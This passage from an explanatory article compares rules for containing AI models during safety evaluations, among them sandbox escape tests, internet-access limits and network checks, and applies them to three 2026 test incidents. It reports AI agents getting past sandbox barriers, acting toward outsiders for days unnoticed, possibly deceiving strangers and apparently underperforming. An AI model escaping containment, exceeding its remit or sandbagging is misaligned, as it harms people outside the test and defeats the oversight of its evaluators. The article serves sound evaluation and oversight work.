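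Evaluators can also give the model more freedom in stages. Under Anthropic's practices for partners, the model tries to escape the sandbox, offline and under supervision, before the evaluation begins. The evaluator then learns something about the model's skill before relying on the sandbox for thousands of runs.

A short early stage of testing can miss rare misbehaviour, and an offline one can't show how the model would treat real people. An agent that fails to escape a sandbox may still deceive a stranger once its evaluator gives it internet access.

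AISI's August report suggests a way to rely less on estimates. AISI concluded that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and should limit in advance what it could do, so that containment does not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. An evaluator who follows this advice can set a model's access without first knowing how well the model behaves.

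But the evaluator still needs some idea of how skilled the model is, because a skilled one may get past the barriers, as OpenAI's agents did. The advice is also hard to follow when the test is meant to show what an agent does with open access to real services, because blocking those services limits what the evaluator can learn about how the agent uses them.

AISI's approach still seems the soundest starting point, because its mistakes usually do less harm. An evaluator who wrongly assumes that a model is dangerous gets a somewhat less realistic test and may have to repeat it with more access, but if the evaluator wrongly assumes that the model is safe, people outside the test may have to deal with an attack.

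### Applying the rules to three past tests

Three tests from 2026 show how much the outcome depends on which rule applies. The table applies each rule as if it had been in force at the time, and applies AISI's rule to other evaluators' tests as well.

| Test | Anthropic's practices for partners | AISI's current rule | Anthropic's suspension of live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test in July | Refused with open internet access, allowed offline | Probably limited to downloads | Does not apply to outside evaluators |
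| Mythos 5's package exercise at Irregular | Allowed offline, after a check that the network was closed | Allowed offline, since nobody had asked for internet access | No effect, since Anthropic believed the network was already closed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's browsing test | Does not apply | Allowed or limited, depending on the justification | Refused |

AISI's hacking test would not have qualified for an exception under Anthropic's criteria, because agents had taken actions involving outsiders for up to three days before AISI noticed. Under AISI's current rule, the agents' need for tools would have justified letting them download software, but not letting them open accounts or post messages.

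Anthropic's exception might not formally cover a similar test of Mythos 5 today. Anthropic wrote the exception for unreleased models, and at the end of August it was still preparing separate practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

In the package exercise, Anthropic was testing a model in an environment it believed was offline. A rule about when to grant internet access would have made no difference, because nobody knew the model had access. The network check before each run was the part of Anthropic's practices that could have helped.

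The browsing test is the hardest case for the published rules. Neither Anthropic's practices for partners nor the Australian guidance would have covered it, because it did not measure cyber capability. An evaluator could easily have justified internet access, since the test was meant to show how the model handled a variety of live pages. Of these rules, only the suspension would clearly have prevented the false tip.

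### The burden on independent evaluators

Strict rules can also make testing worse. An evaluator that follows Anthropic's practices needs a hardened sandbox, ideally a second one around it for escape tests, and real-time monitoring of every run. Several teams at AISI spent about two months strengthening its security, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. A small research group has no such help and may stop testing for dangerous cyber abilities.

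Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Safety checks that took two days would use up 40 per cent of a five-day evaluation. Evaluators with less time and less access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Sharing the work would help. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would leave developers and evaluators with less to negotiate each time, and that developers could appoint a staff member to coordinate each evaluation. Developers could also give evaluators more time, though that might delay a release. Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own evaluations as it has for partners, so the burden does not fall only on outsiders.

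Developers can also make up for some of the lost network access by letting evaluators see more of the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit on its ability. But this access increases the risk that someone will steal the model, and evaluators can't use it to find out whether an agent could get past a real website's defences and open an account.

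The objection is therefore weaker for tests that need the internet only for tools and information than for tests that depend on real services or real people. AISI's new network controls are meant to preserve the realism its tests need while limiting what agents can reach. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may change as models become stronger.

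The rules also give developers influence over the tests of their own products. Anthropic helps decide whether an outside evaluator can use the internet, and OpenAI assesses similar requests. Both have a reason to avoid another incident, but a developer might also benefit if a restricted test makes its model look less dangerous. Neither Anthropic's practices nor OpenAI's August announcement mentions a way to appeal. If a developer refuses a request, the evaluator can say so when it reports its results, unless its contract forbids this, so readers know that a low score may partly reflect the missing access.
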